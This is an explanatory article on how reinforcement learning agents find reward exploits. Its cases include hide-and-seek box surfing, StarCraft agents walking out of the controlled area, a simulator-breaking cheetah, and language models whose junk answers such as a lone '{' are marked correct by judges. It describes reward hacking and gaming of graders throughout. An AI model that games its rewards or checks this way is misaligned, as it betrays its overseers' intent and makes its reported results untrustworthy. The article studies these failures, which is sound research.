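# Off-manifold exploits found by reinforcement learning in control and games

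## What is an off-manifold exploit, and how is it assumed to be found?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. Programs trained this way have beaten the best humans at Go and poker, but they have also long found ways to raise the score that nobody intended. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek, and after 380 million games the seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them across the arena to the hiders' shelter. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that they had expected the game to run out of new strategies well before that.

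Box surfing, as the team called it, is a mild example of an exploit, which is a behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the reward, the simulator or another agent, without doing the intended task. Stranger exploits are often called "off-manifold", a term from research on image classifiers. One might naturally assume that only an attacker deliberately searching for weak spots would find these exploits, but whether that is right depends on what "off-manifold" means and what counts as searching.

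### Agents, policies and rewards

In the hide-and-seek game, the *agents*, which choose the actions, are the hiders and seekers. They can move, grab objects and lock them in place. The *environment* is everything else, including the walls, boxes, ramps and the physics engine that computes how they move. At each time step, an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a *reward*. The hiders get +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the reverse. One complete game, called an *episode*, lasts 240 steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

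The *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and nowadays it is usually a neural network. In the standard notation, which Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, also uses, $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $r$ a reward and $\pi$ the policy, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

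$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The small $\pi$ under the expectation matters a good deal. The average runs over the episodes that this policy itself produces, and what would happen in situations it never gets into has no effect on the total.

In *on-policy* training, the current policy plays a batch of episodes. The algorithm compares each action's outcome with the prediction of a second network, the critic, then raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy plays the next one. Baker and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm of this type. The agent is given no demonstrations, and reward can't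 reinforce an action that the policy never tries.

But in a standard run, the hiders needed 132 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away from the seekers, a strategy that came before box surfing. The team's computers ran those episodes in 34 hours.

The *starting policy* is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. In hide-and-seek it produces random movements, while in a language model it is a pretrained network that already writes fluent text. This difference will matter for much of what follows.

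### Surprises that are not exploits

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm exploited this by flipping the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without stacking anything.

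A behaviour can be very far from anything humans do without being an exploit. An example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the AlphaGo researcher David Silver recalls that Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move broke the conventions of human play and helped to win the game, which is what AlphaGo's designers wanted from it. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

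Box surfing is an intermediate case. The seekers found the hiders, so in one sense they did their job, but they relied on a quirk in the movement rules that let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground.

### Off which manifold?

The word "manifold" comes from geometry, by way of image recognition. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like static. Pictures of recognisable letters are thought to lie on a thin surface inside it, called the data manifold. Tilting a letter or changing its font would move the picture along this surface.

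In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used this picture to study adversarial examples, images with a slight alteration that makes a classifier get them wrong. They generated their own images of letters so that they knew the manifold exactly, then measured how far the altered images lay from it. The nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original letter, which means the alteration had moved the image roughly straight off the manifold.

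They also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, such as a handwritten 8 with its tail removed, so being off the manifold and fooling the network are separate properties. These on-manifold examples were much harder to produce, but *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on real datasets, on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. Outside of synthetic data, both groups had to approximate the manifold because the true one is unknown.

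The term "off-manifold" is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because a walking robot that starts from random motion, for example, has no dataset to define a manifold. The term then has no meaning until someone names a reference, and at least three are in use: what the designers expected, what some learned network was trained on, and what the starting policy already does.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses three different references for drift: the starting policy, the data and the designers' expectations. The paper studies image generators tuned to human preferences, and counts a tuned generator as having drifted when it produces images that the pretrained generator could not. This makes the starting policy the reference. The paper also treats the pretrained generator's output as a stand-in for natural images, which is a claim about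 data. It then warns that drift would be more dangerous in robotics because there it means "unexpected behavior", which is a claim about what designers expect. The three references may coincide for a good image generator, but in general they differ.

Fort-building in hide-and-seek is a clear example of behaviour that the designers expected even though it was far from the starting policy. According to Quanta Magazine, the programmers had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts. A random policy does not build forts, and the hiders needed about 25 million episodes to learn how.

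The Lego block example is probably the reverse. The task's designers did not foresee the flip, but an arm that is still moving randomly will presumably knock a block over long before it stacks one.

A behaviour can be off a network's training data even if it is ordinary for the policy that produces it. Suppose a simulated wrestler has trained only against opponents who stay on their feet, then faces an untrained opponent that falls over immediately. Lying on the mat is ordinary for that opponent's starting policy, but the wrestler's network has never encountered it and may do anything in response. The same thing can happen to a *reward model*, a network trained to predict human judgements and used to supply the reward. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) attributes much reward hacking (the usual name for exploits in language models) to high scores for answers outside the reward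 model's training data. A physics engine has no training data, so a simulator bug can't be off-manifold in this sense.

Distance from the starting policy is a matter of degree, because a language model gives every string of text some probability, however small. One can measure it by sampling. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined 14 families of junk answers that language models acting as judges sometimes mark as correct, such as a lone "{". A small model answering maths problems produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200. When the researchers mixed such strings into the model's fine-tuning data, at up to 4% of the examples for each family, the model began to produce them regularly. The strings and the judges had not changed, so whether a lone "{" is off-distribution depends on the starting policy.

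### Searching for failure on purpose

Adversarial search is any search whose stated aim is to find inputs that make a particular system fail. It takes three common forms.

The best known is to follow gradients into the input. Ordinary training computes how the error changes with each weight in the network and nudges the weights to make the error smaller. An attacker runs the same computation with the weights held still and nudges the *input* to make the error larger. In symbols, for a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, the attacker solves

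$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and the constraint says that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Nicholas Carlini, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly. After an alteration too slight to notice, the same classifier is 99% confident that it is looking at guacamole.

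A toy classifier illustrates why random noise is a weaker attack than following the gradient. The classifier adds up 784 pixels, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight of size $w$. If the attacker shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction the gradient indicates, all the shifts push the total the same way, and it moves by $784\,\epsilon w$. If a coin flip decides the direction for each pixel, most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon w = 28\,\epsilon w$. Following the gradient therefore moves the total about 28 times as far with the same change per pixel, and the gap widens as images get bigger. Real networks are more complicated than this one.

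An attacker who cannot see inside the system can try many inputs and keep the ones that work. Lyu and colleagues did a version of this by submitting each of their junk strings to seven judges on 471 maths problems. One judge, a model built specifically to check answers, accepted "{" as correct on 63% of the problems.

Researchers can also train an attacker by reinforcement learning. In a 2020 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Adam Gleave said that most work on attacks had assumed an attacker who slightly alters an existing input. His team instead trained an agent to beat one specific opponent in a shared game. This kind of attacker, called an adversarial policy, can influence its opponent's inputs only by moving its own body, within the rules, where the opponent can see it.

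This last form makes the boundary hard to draw. The attacker learns by the same kind of algorithm as an ordinary game-playing agent, and both get reward when the opponent loses. They differ in the purpose of the experiment and, usually, in that the victim is frozen. Its network no longer changes, so any weakness it has remains.

### The assumption in two strengths

The strong form of the assumption is that *only* adversarial search finds off-manifold exploits. Carlini comes close to this view for image classifiers, saying there is "basically exactly one way" to generate adversarial examples, which is gradient descent. But that remark is about tiny changes to images, where the arithmetic above applies. Few people who train agents would hold the strong form in general. In the blog post accompanying the hide-and-seek paper, Baker and colleagues wrote that agents "quite often" find an unintended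 way to exploit the environment or the physics engine. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020.

The weak form is that ordinary training can find such exploits but does so too rarely to matter. This is harder to dismiss, and the junk answers give it some support. Lyu and colleagues trained their small model, with no junk in its fine-tuning data, against the judge that so often accepted "{". Over the whole run of 76,800 responses, the model produced five junk answers across all the families and never learned to use the exploit. Alex Turner makes a related argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He is confident that graders have adversarial inputs but thinks an agent has reason to look for them only if it cares about the grade itself.

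Still, "too rarely" depends on the number of tries, and 76,800 is very few compared with 380 million. In his talk, Carlini also argues that if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, randomness alone won't either. That seems right, but it leaves open how many of the failures an adversary *can* cause would also happen without one. Reinforcement learning is also only partly random, because it keeps whatever earned reward and builds its next tries on that.

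How much any particular case counts against the weak form comes down to four questions:

1. Off which reference was the behaviour?
2. Was anyone looking for a flaw?
3. Was the target fixed, or did it change in response?
4. By what steps did training reach the exploit?

Naming the reference guards against the confusion described above, between behaviour that surprised the designers and behaviour that the starting policy almost never produced. A case is evidence about ordinary training only if no one was looking for the exploit. An adversarial policy may reveal a lot about its victim, but it isn't such evidence, because someone set out to find the weakness.

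A fixed target matters because an exploit can keep earning reward against it. A bug in a physics engine earns as much reward on the millionth use as on the first, whereas an opponent that is still training can learn to counter an exploit. Hide-and-seek had both fixed physics and learning opponents. After meeting enough seekers that surfed on boxes, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

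The weak form depends on the steps between the starting policy and the exploit. If a single lucky accident is enough to reach the exploit, the exploit is as rare as that accident. But when training reaches it through a chain of skills, each of which increased reward, its probability under the starting policy is a poor guide to whether training will find it. Box surfing required a ramp, and the seekers had been using ramps for well over 200 million episodes by the time it appeared.

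## How can ordinary reinforcement learning reach a behaviour that nobody foresaw?

Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that trained the hide-and-seek agents, elaborates on a much simpler and older rule. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the rule REINFORCE. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $R$, the rule changes the weights $\theta$ of its network by

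$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction to nudge the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the reward the agent would normally get from that state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ keeps the nudge small. The action becomes more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an episode with many steps, the algorithm sums this term over all the steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the procedure to supervised learning with the agent's own actions as the labels, each weighted by how well it turned out.

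Williams proved that, on average, these updates point towards higher expected reward. The proof doesn't require knowing how the environment turns actions into rewards, and the formula has no term for it. A gradient-based attack on an image classifier has to compute gradients through the classifier, whereas a policy gradient needs only the score. The physics engine can therefore be a black box full of bugs, and reward from a bug enters $R$ in the same way as reward from walking properly.

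### No reward without a first try

The formula only ever contains actions that the agent took. How much this matters is easiest to see in the simplest setting, where the policy has a separate adjustable number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action in each state. Using the standard form of the gradient, which Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, also use, the average push on that number works out as

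$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} \;\propto\; d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$, and the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ does than the policy's average from there. The push is therefore frequency times benefit. An exploit that comes up once in a million steps and beats the average by 1,000 points gets the same average push as an action that comes up every other step and beats it by 0.002. (For language models graded by a judge, the analogous product is called exposure: how often the starting policy produces a pattern, times how often the judge wrongly accepts it.)

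That is only the average over infinitely many samples. In an actual run, the exploit's reward contributes nothing until the policy first produces the exploit.

The probability of an untried action can still change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how penalising a language model's outputs spreads the lost probability over outputs it did not produce. In a neural network, all the actions also share the same weights, so reinforcing one action tends to make similar actions more likely. Both effects can move a policy towards an exploit, but the size of the exploit's reward has no influence until the policy first tries it.

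Williams's algorithms rely on randomness in the learner's behaviour to try new actions, although he notes that other learners could search systematically. OpenAI's tutorial page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* says that this randomness typically shrinks during training, because the updates favour rewards that the policy has already found. The policy may then get stuck with a mediocre solution. So an exploit has to turn up while the policy is still varied enough to produce it.

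### A lucky sample or a slope

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reach an unforeseen behaviour in two ways. In the first, a lucky sample, the policy produces the complete exploit by chance, and the reward makes a repeat more likely. The flipped Lego block is probably an example. In the second, a series of small changes leads from the policy's current behaviour to the exploit, and ordinary training follows it because each change increases the reward. By the time the policy produces the exploit, doing so takes only a small variation on what it already does.

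One lucky sample is rarely enough to establish a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour starts at one in a million and each success multiplies its probability by 1.1. The first success takes a million tries on average and raises the probability to only 1.1 in a million. Reaching 10% takes about 120 successes and about 11 million tries in total, nearly all of them while the behaviour is still very rare. During that time, thousands of unrelated updates also change the weights and may well undo the gains. That would fit the result for the small language model, which gave a handful of junk answers but never learned to give them regularly.

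An agent can find a distant exploit in a practical number of attempts if its reward increases along the way. Without those increases, it would have to find the exploit by chance. Suppose the exploit takes 12 steps in a row, with one right choice among 10 at each step. An agent choosing at random would get the whole sequence right once in $10^{12}$ attempts on average. In 380 million attempts, the number of games in the hide-and-seek run, it would have only about a 1 in 2,600 chance of succeeding even once.

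Now suppose that every right step earns some reward and that the agent keeps each step once it has found it. It then needs about 10 tries for the first step, 10 for the second and so on, or about 120 tries in total. The exploit is the same and so is its probability under the starting policy, but the agent finds it around 8 billion times faster. Partial help goes a long way too:

| When the agent earns reward | Average number of tries |
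|---|---|
| After every right step | about 120 |
| After every 3 right steps | about 4,000 |
| After every 6 right steps | about 2 million |
| Only after all 12 steps | 1 trillion |

Real training is messier, since a policy gradient never makes a step permanent after one success. But the bottom row matches a result by Agarwal and colleagues, who analyse a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. They prove that the gradient at the start can be exponentially small in the length of the chain. An agent estimating that gradient from samples would almost always get exactly zero.

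However, rewards along the way help only if they lead towards the exploit. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, consider a similar chain with a policy that favours moving away from the far end at every state. The expected time to reach the far end is again exponential in the number of states. If ordinary reward teaches the agent to favour moving away, training makes the exploit harder to find than it was for a random policy.

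### Moving closer without knowing it

In robotics, actions are usually continuous numbers, such as the force a motor applies, and "one right choice in 10" doesn't apply. A common policy draws each action from a bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ that the network outputs and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that sets how much it explores. The REINFORCE update for the mean is

$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

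If an action above the mean beats the baseline, the mean moves up.

An imaginary running robot has a motor command that is a single number. Whenever the command exceeds 1.5, a fault in the physics engine makes it miscalculate the contact with the ground and throw the robot forward. At the start of training, the robot's commands are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold is therefore five standard deviations above the mean, and the robot triggers the fault about 3 times in 10 million actions.

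But pushing harder also makes the robot run faster in the intended way. Commands slightly above the mean do slightly better, so training raises the mean. When the mean reaches 0.9, the fault is only two standard deviations away, and 2.3% of actions trigger it.

| Mean command | Distance to the fault | How often an action triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million |
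| 0.3 | 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.6 | 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 |
| 0.9 | 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 |

The reward for normal running made the fault about 80,000 times easier to hit, without any influence from the fault itself. An exploit that was extremely unusual for the starting policy had become a fairly routine fluctuation by the time it was discovered. The reward from the fault took over only after that.

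The same example shows how a slope can fail to lead the agent to the fault. Suppose running without exploiting the fault works best at a command of 0.5. The mean would settle there, and if the noise had shrunk to 0.2, the fault would again be five standard deviations away. Agents therefore find exploits this way only near the path of ordinary improvement, and they might never find a far worse bug elsewhere.

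### What extends the reach

Increasing exploration noise is the most direct way to reach distant faults. Raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 would put the robot's fault three standard deviations from the start instead of five. But a robot with very noisy motors falls over a lot, which is one reason people limit the noise.

Another way is to take more samples. At 3 in 10 million, the fault has about a 3% chance of appearing in 100,000 actions and about a 94% chance of appearing in 10 million. Simulated training can take far more. At 240 steps per game, each hide-and-seek agent went through some 91 billion steps over the whole run, and an event this rare would turn up about 26,000 times even without any slope. The number of samples alone may therefore be enough to find faults that a single odd action can trigger. More samples help much less with long sequences, because each additional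 step in the 12-step example multiplies the number of tries needed by 10.

The size of the network also matters, because a policy can only settle on a behaviour that its network can represent. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated bodies to reach target positions, using networks of different depths. With 4 layers, a humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16, it walked. When a wall blocked its way, it could not get past with 64 layers, but with 256 it learned to fold forward and lever itself over the top, or to sit on the wall and worm its way across. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of improving gradually. These behaviours would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks, though they aren't exploits, since the humanoid was supposed to reach the target.

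Wang and colleagues also tested whether the larger networks found better behaviour or just learned better from it. One network, the "collector", gathered all the experience, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow and explored poorly, both learners did badly. Extra capacity couldn't make up for missing experience, which fits the earlier point that a behaviour must be tried before it can be rewarded. These results may not generalise to other algorithms. The one tested is not on-policy, because it stores and reuses old experience, and extra depth brought no gain or even did harm with two more conventional algorithms, SAC and TD3.

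An agent with finer control over its actions can trigger flaws that coarse control rules out. If a fault occurs only for commands from 1.55 to 1.60, an agent with steps of 0.05 can trigger it, but an agent limited to multiples of 0.25 never will, no matter how long it trains.

Finally, opponents that are also learning can create new ways to improve. In a fixed environment, learning stops when no small change improves the reward. If an opponent learns to counter the current behaviour, that behaviour no longer earns the same reward, and changes that used to be useless become useful. The seekers in hide-and-seek had little reason to use ramps before the hiders built forts, and little reason to surf on boxes before the hiders locked the ramps away. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver describes self-play in Go as stacking "micro discoveries" on top of each other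 millions of times. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that humans had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. The same process will build towards an exploit just as readily as towards legitimate play like this.

### Testing whether capability brings on exploits

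If this is right, making an agent more capable should sometimes make it behave worse, because it can reach exploits that a weaker agent cannot. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four environments: a traffic simulator in which the agent controls some of the cars, a pandemic simulator in which it sets lockdown rules, a simulator of diabetic patients in which it doses insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which it flies a plane.

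For each environment, the researchers wrote down a true reward that captured what they wanted, then trained agents on a flawed *proxy* reward. Some of the nine proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, and others replaced one quantity with another that sounds similar. In the traffic simulator, for example, the true reward depended on commute times, and one proxy used average speed instead. The researchers used the true reward only to measure the effect of maximising the proxy.

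Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the networks by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the change came suddenly at some threshold, which the researchers call a phase transition.

In the traffic simulator, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, which slows down the traffic behind them. Agents with small networks let their car merge, but agents with networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, while anyone stuck on the ramp never finished their commute.

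Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration more or less coarsely. Rounding less coarsely left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, which had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward.

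Most of this is limited as evidence about ordinary training because the researchers planted the flaws themselves. They did not tell the agents to look for the flaws, though, and one exploit was not planned at all. One version of Riverraid rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, which let them survive without shooting. The agents may have learned this exploit differently from the one in which a car stops on the ramp. The reward for average speed is given at every step, and a car that hesitates a little longer lets a few more cars pass at full speed, so small increases in reward plausibly led to stopping. It seems more likely that agents halted the plane by chance during exploration. Pan and colleagues did not trace how either exploit was learned, so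 this is a guess.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

The exploits have held up well in later experiments. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to three of the four environments, leaving out Riverraid and reversing the roles of the two rewards for the diabetic patients. They started from a sensible *base policy* in each, such as a standard model of human driving, and confirmed that the proxy was reasonable under it. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When they then trained on the proxy in the traffic simulator, the true reward fell from −2.28 thousand under the base policy to −57.38 thousand. In the pandemic simulator it fell from −12.26 to −29.57.

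One explanation is that training led to states and actions that were very rare under the base policy, where the link between the proxy and true reward no longer held. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so nobody designing a reward function would have thought to check how much reward a car would get for doing so.

Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that small changes in behaviour can add up over many steps, which the one-step examples above don't show. Their insulin-dosing agent had a proxy reward that favoured spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is close to the base policy at every step, but after enough steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Penalising the agent for unusual *actions* therefore failed to improve on the base policy's true reward in either the glucose or the pandemic simulator, even with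 the best setting of the penalty. Penalising it for reaching unusual *states* did improve on it in both.

Greater capability does not always make things worse. Pan and colleagues reported that it did for five of nine proxies, which they had chosen because they were flawed. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimised the proxy harder and harder. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nobody writes reward functions at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the decline happens in practice.

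Experiments on language models have not settled whether larger networks find exploits sooner, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers the closest parallel to the 2022 result. It used a separate reference model to measure the quality of policies trained under judges that reason before they grade. The quality of a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around training step 130 and then declined. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so it improved faster before its decline.

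But size made no visible difference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak judge awarding credit. At all three sizes, the share of credit that the judge awarded wrongly started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, and found that larger models exploited the reward less, though the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters with the better reward design.

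These results may conflict less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues trained all their agents from random behaviour, so a bigger network mainly changed what the agents could learn. A bigger language model also starts with a different policy, and it can solve more of the problems as intended, which leaves less reward to gain by cheating.

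## Which simulator and game-engine faults have agents found while only maximising reward?

The researchers accidentally found the bug that halted the plane in Riverraid during an experiment in which they had planted the other flaws. Other teams, who had planted no flaws, trained agents to play a game or move a robot, then discovered that the agents were relying on a fault in the physics engine or the game software. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumes something false about the simulator, usually without noticing the assumption.

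The designers therefore did not expect these behaviours, almost by definition. The cases vary a lot in how far the behaviours were from the starting policy and how training reached them.

### Hide-and-seek

In the first versions of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge. Hiders got a head start, and some learned to grab a box or a wall and back away from the seekers forever behind it. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders who did this would always win. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders learned it only "in rare cases". These accounts can both be true if hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won when they used it.

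The team responded by walling in the play area and adding a 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square, in a game where an ordinary step gains or loses 1 point. This stopped the running, but the hiders then found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the new walls at the right angle, the physics engine let it pass through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers also found a contact fault that let them launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

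Box surfing developed more gradually. After the hiders learned to build forts, the seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use a ramp to climb in. The hiders then took 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. Box surfing appeared roughly 270 million games later.

Surfing relies on a quirk that lets agents push themselves along while off the ground, and on the grab action, which ties an agent to the nearest object. A seeker standing on a box can therefore move the box by grabbing it and pushing itself sideways. Since the ramps were locked at the edge, the seekers brought a box to a ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort.

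By then the seekers already dragged objects, climbed ramps and jumped into forts, so the only new behaviour was moving while on top of a box. The exploit was fairly close to the policy that discovered it, though far from the starting policy.

The hiders learned to lock every box before building, but this only partly worked, and their reward kept falling afterwards. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. The flaw in the movement rule remained, and the seekers could still gain reward by exploiting it against small teams.

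The agents were similarly persistent in a variant of the game where seekers collect food and hiders try to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase, when seekers cannot move, to push the seekers into a corner and box them in. The team tried different penalties for hiders that went near the outer wall, but the hiders found some version of the trick every time. It appeared after 35 billion steps of experience with no penalty, and after 140 billion with a penalty throughout the game. In the latter case, the hiders learned to push the seekers with a long box so that they could keep their distance from the wall.

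### StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles built in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only that soldier's immediate surroundings, while the game's scripted AI controls the other side. Researchers can choose a detailed reward, with points for damage, kills and victory, or a sparse one that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

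Jakob Foerster, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without the detailed reward, the agents were walking out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Once they were outside, the game took back control of its units, and the built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", fought the battle for them. Because rewards were going up, the team thought the agents were learning to fight until it looked at the battles.

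Nobody was looking for a flaw here, and the opponent was a script that never learns. Foerster does not describe how training reached the exploit, but the agents probably found it by chance. Because the reward came only at the end, untrained agents would have had to coordinate a whole battle before they earned anything, whereas leaving the area takes no coordination. In battles where both sides have the same units, a team controlled by the same script as its opponent should also win a fair share of the time. That is a large advantage for agents that otherwise lose nearly every battle, and they didn't have to stray far from random movement to get it.

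The team fixed the fault by stopping the built-in AI from taking over at the boundary. They could instead have penalised agents for leaving. Whether a case like this counts as a flaw in the environment or in the reward depends partly on which one people decide to fix.

### The humanoid that moved on its hips

A standard test in simulated robotics rewards a humanoid for moving forward as fast as possible. The episode normally ends if the torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and helps learning, because if a robot walked well and then thrashed on the floor, the later penalties would also count against the good steps.

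*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that looks for many different ways of walking instead of one best way. It keeps a grid of policies, with one axis for the share of time that the left foot touches the ground and the other for the right foot. Each cell is for fast policies with that combination. The algorithm uses Proximal Policy Optimization to estimate how to change the network's weights to increase each of three quantities: speed, left-foot contact and right-foot contact. It then tries random mixtures of the three changes and favours those that fill an empty cell or improve on what a cell already has.

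The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they once removed the height limit to see what new behaviours, if any, the algorithm would find. They had assumed that the corner of the grid where neither foot ever touches the ground was unreachable. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to move on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

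This is weaker evidence about ordinary training than the first two cases. The team was not looking for a flaw, but it had removed a safeguard, the height limit, out of curiosity. Its algorithm also rewarded novelty. It tries mixtures that reduce foot contact, among others, and gives credit for reaching an empty cell even if the policy there is slow. An agent trained only for speed would get no such credit, and with the height limit in place it could not have used the gait at all.

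Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar behaviour in a simulated robot, from a 2019 video, that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They class it as a simulator bug. The hip gait may not involve a bug, because sliding on one's hips is physically possible. The researchers had wrongly assumed that moving forward requires feet.

### The cheetah that broke the simulator

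HalfCheetah, another standard test, rewards a two-dimensional simulated animal with six motors for running fast to the right. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used it in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* to find out whether software could tune a learning algorithm better than a human expert.

The algorithm they tuned trains several networks to predict what the simulator will do next, rather than training a policy network directly. It tries out action sequences on those predictions and carries out the ones that look best, then adds the results to its data and repeats. Each agent got 300 trials of 1,000 steps, taking random actions in the first. Tuning software chose settings such as the learning rate or how far ahead to plan. In the most successful method, population-based training, many agents learn side by side. At regular intervals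 the software replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, then slightly alters the copies' settings.

Zhang and colleagues expected the cheetah to learn to walk and then to run. Some of the tuned agents instead learned to cartwheel repeatedly, which was much faster than running. The best tuned agents scored about ten times as much as agents with an expert's settings. In some runs the cheetah moved so fast that MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for hide-and-seek, could no longer calculate its motion. MuJoCo logged a "Nan, Inf or huge value" warning, meaning that a number in the simulation had become undefined, infinite or extremely large. The team stopped plotting the learning curves once a third of the agents had halted with this error.

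Cartwheeling moves the cheetah to the right very quickly, which is what the agent was rewarded for, and it worked in the real simulator, not only in the networks' predictions. The overflow, by contrast, is plainly a fault, but it stopped the agent's training, so training probably couldn't build on it. The agents reached the invalid states by learning to go faster.

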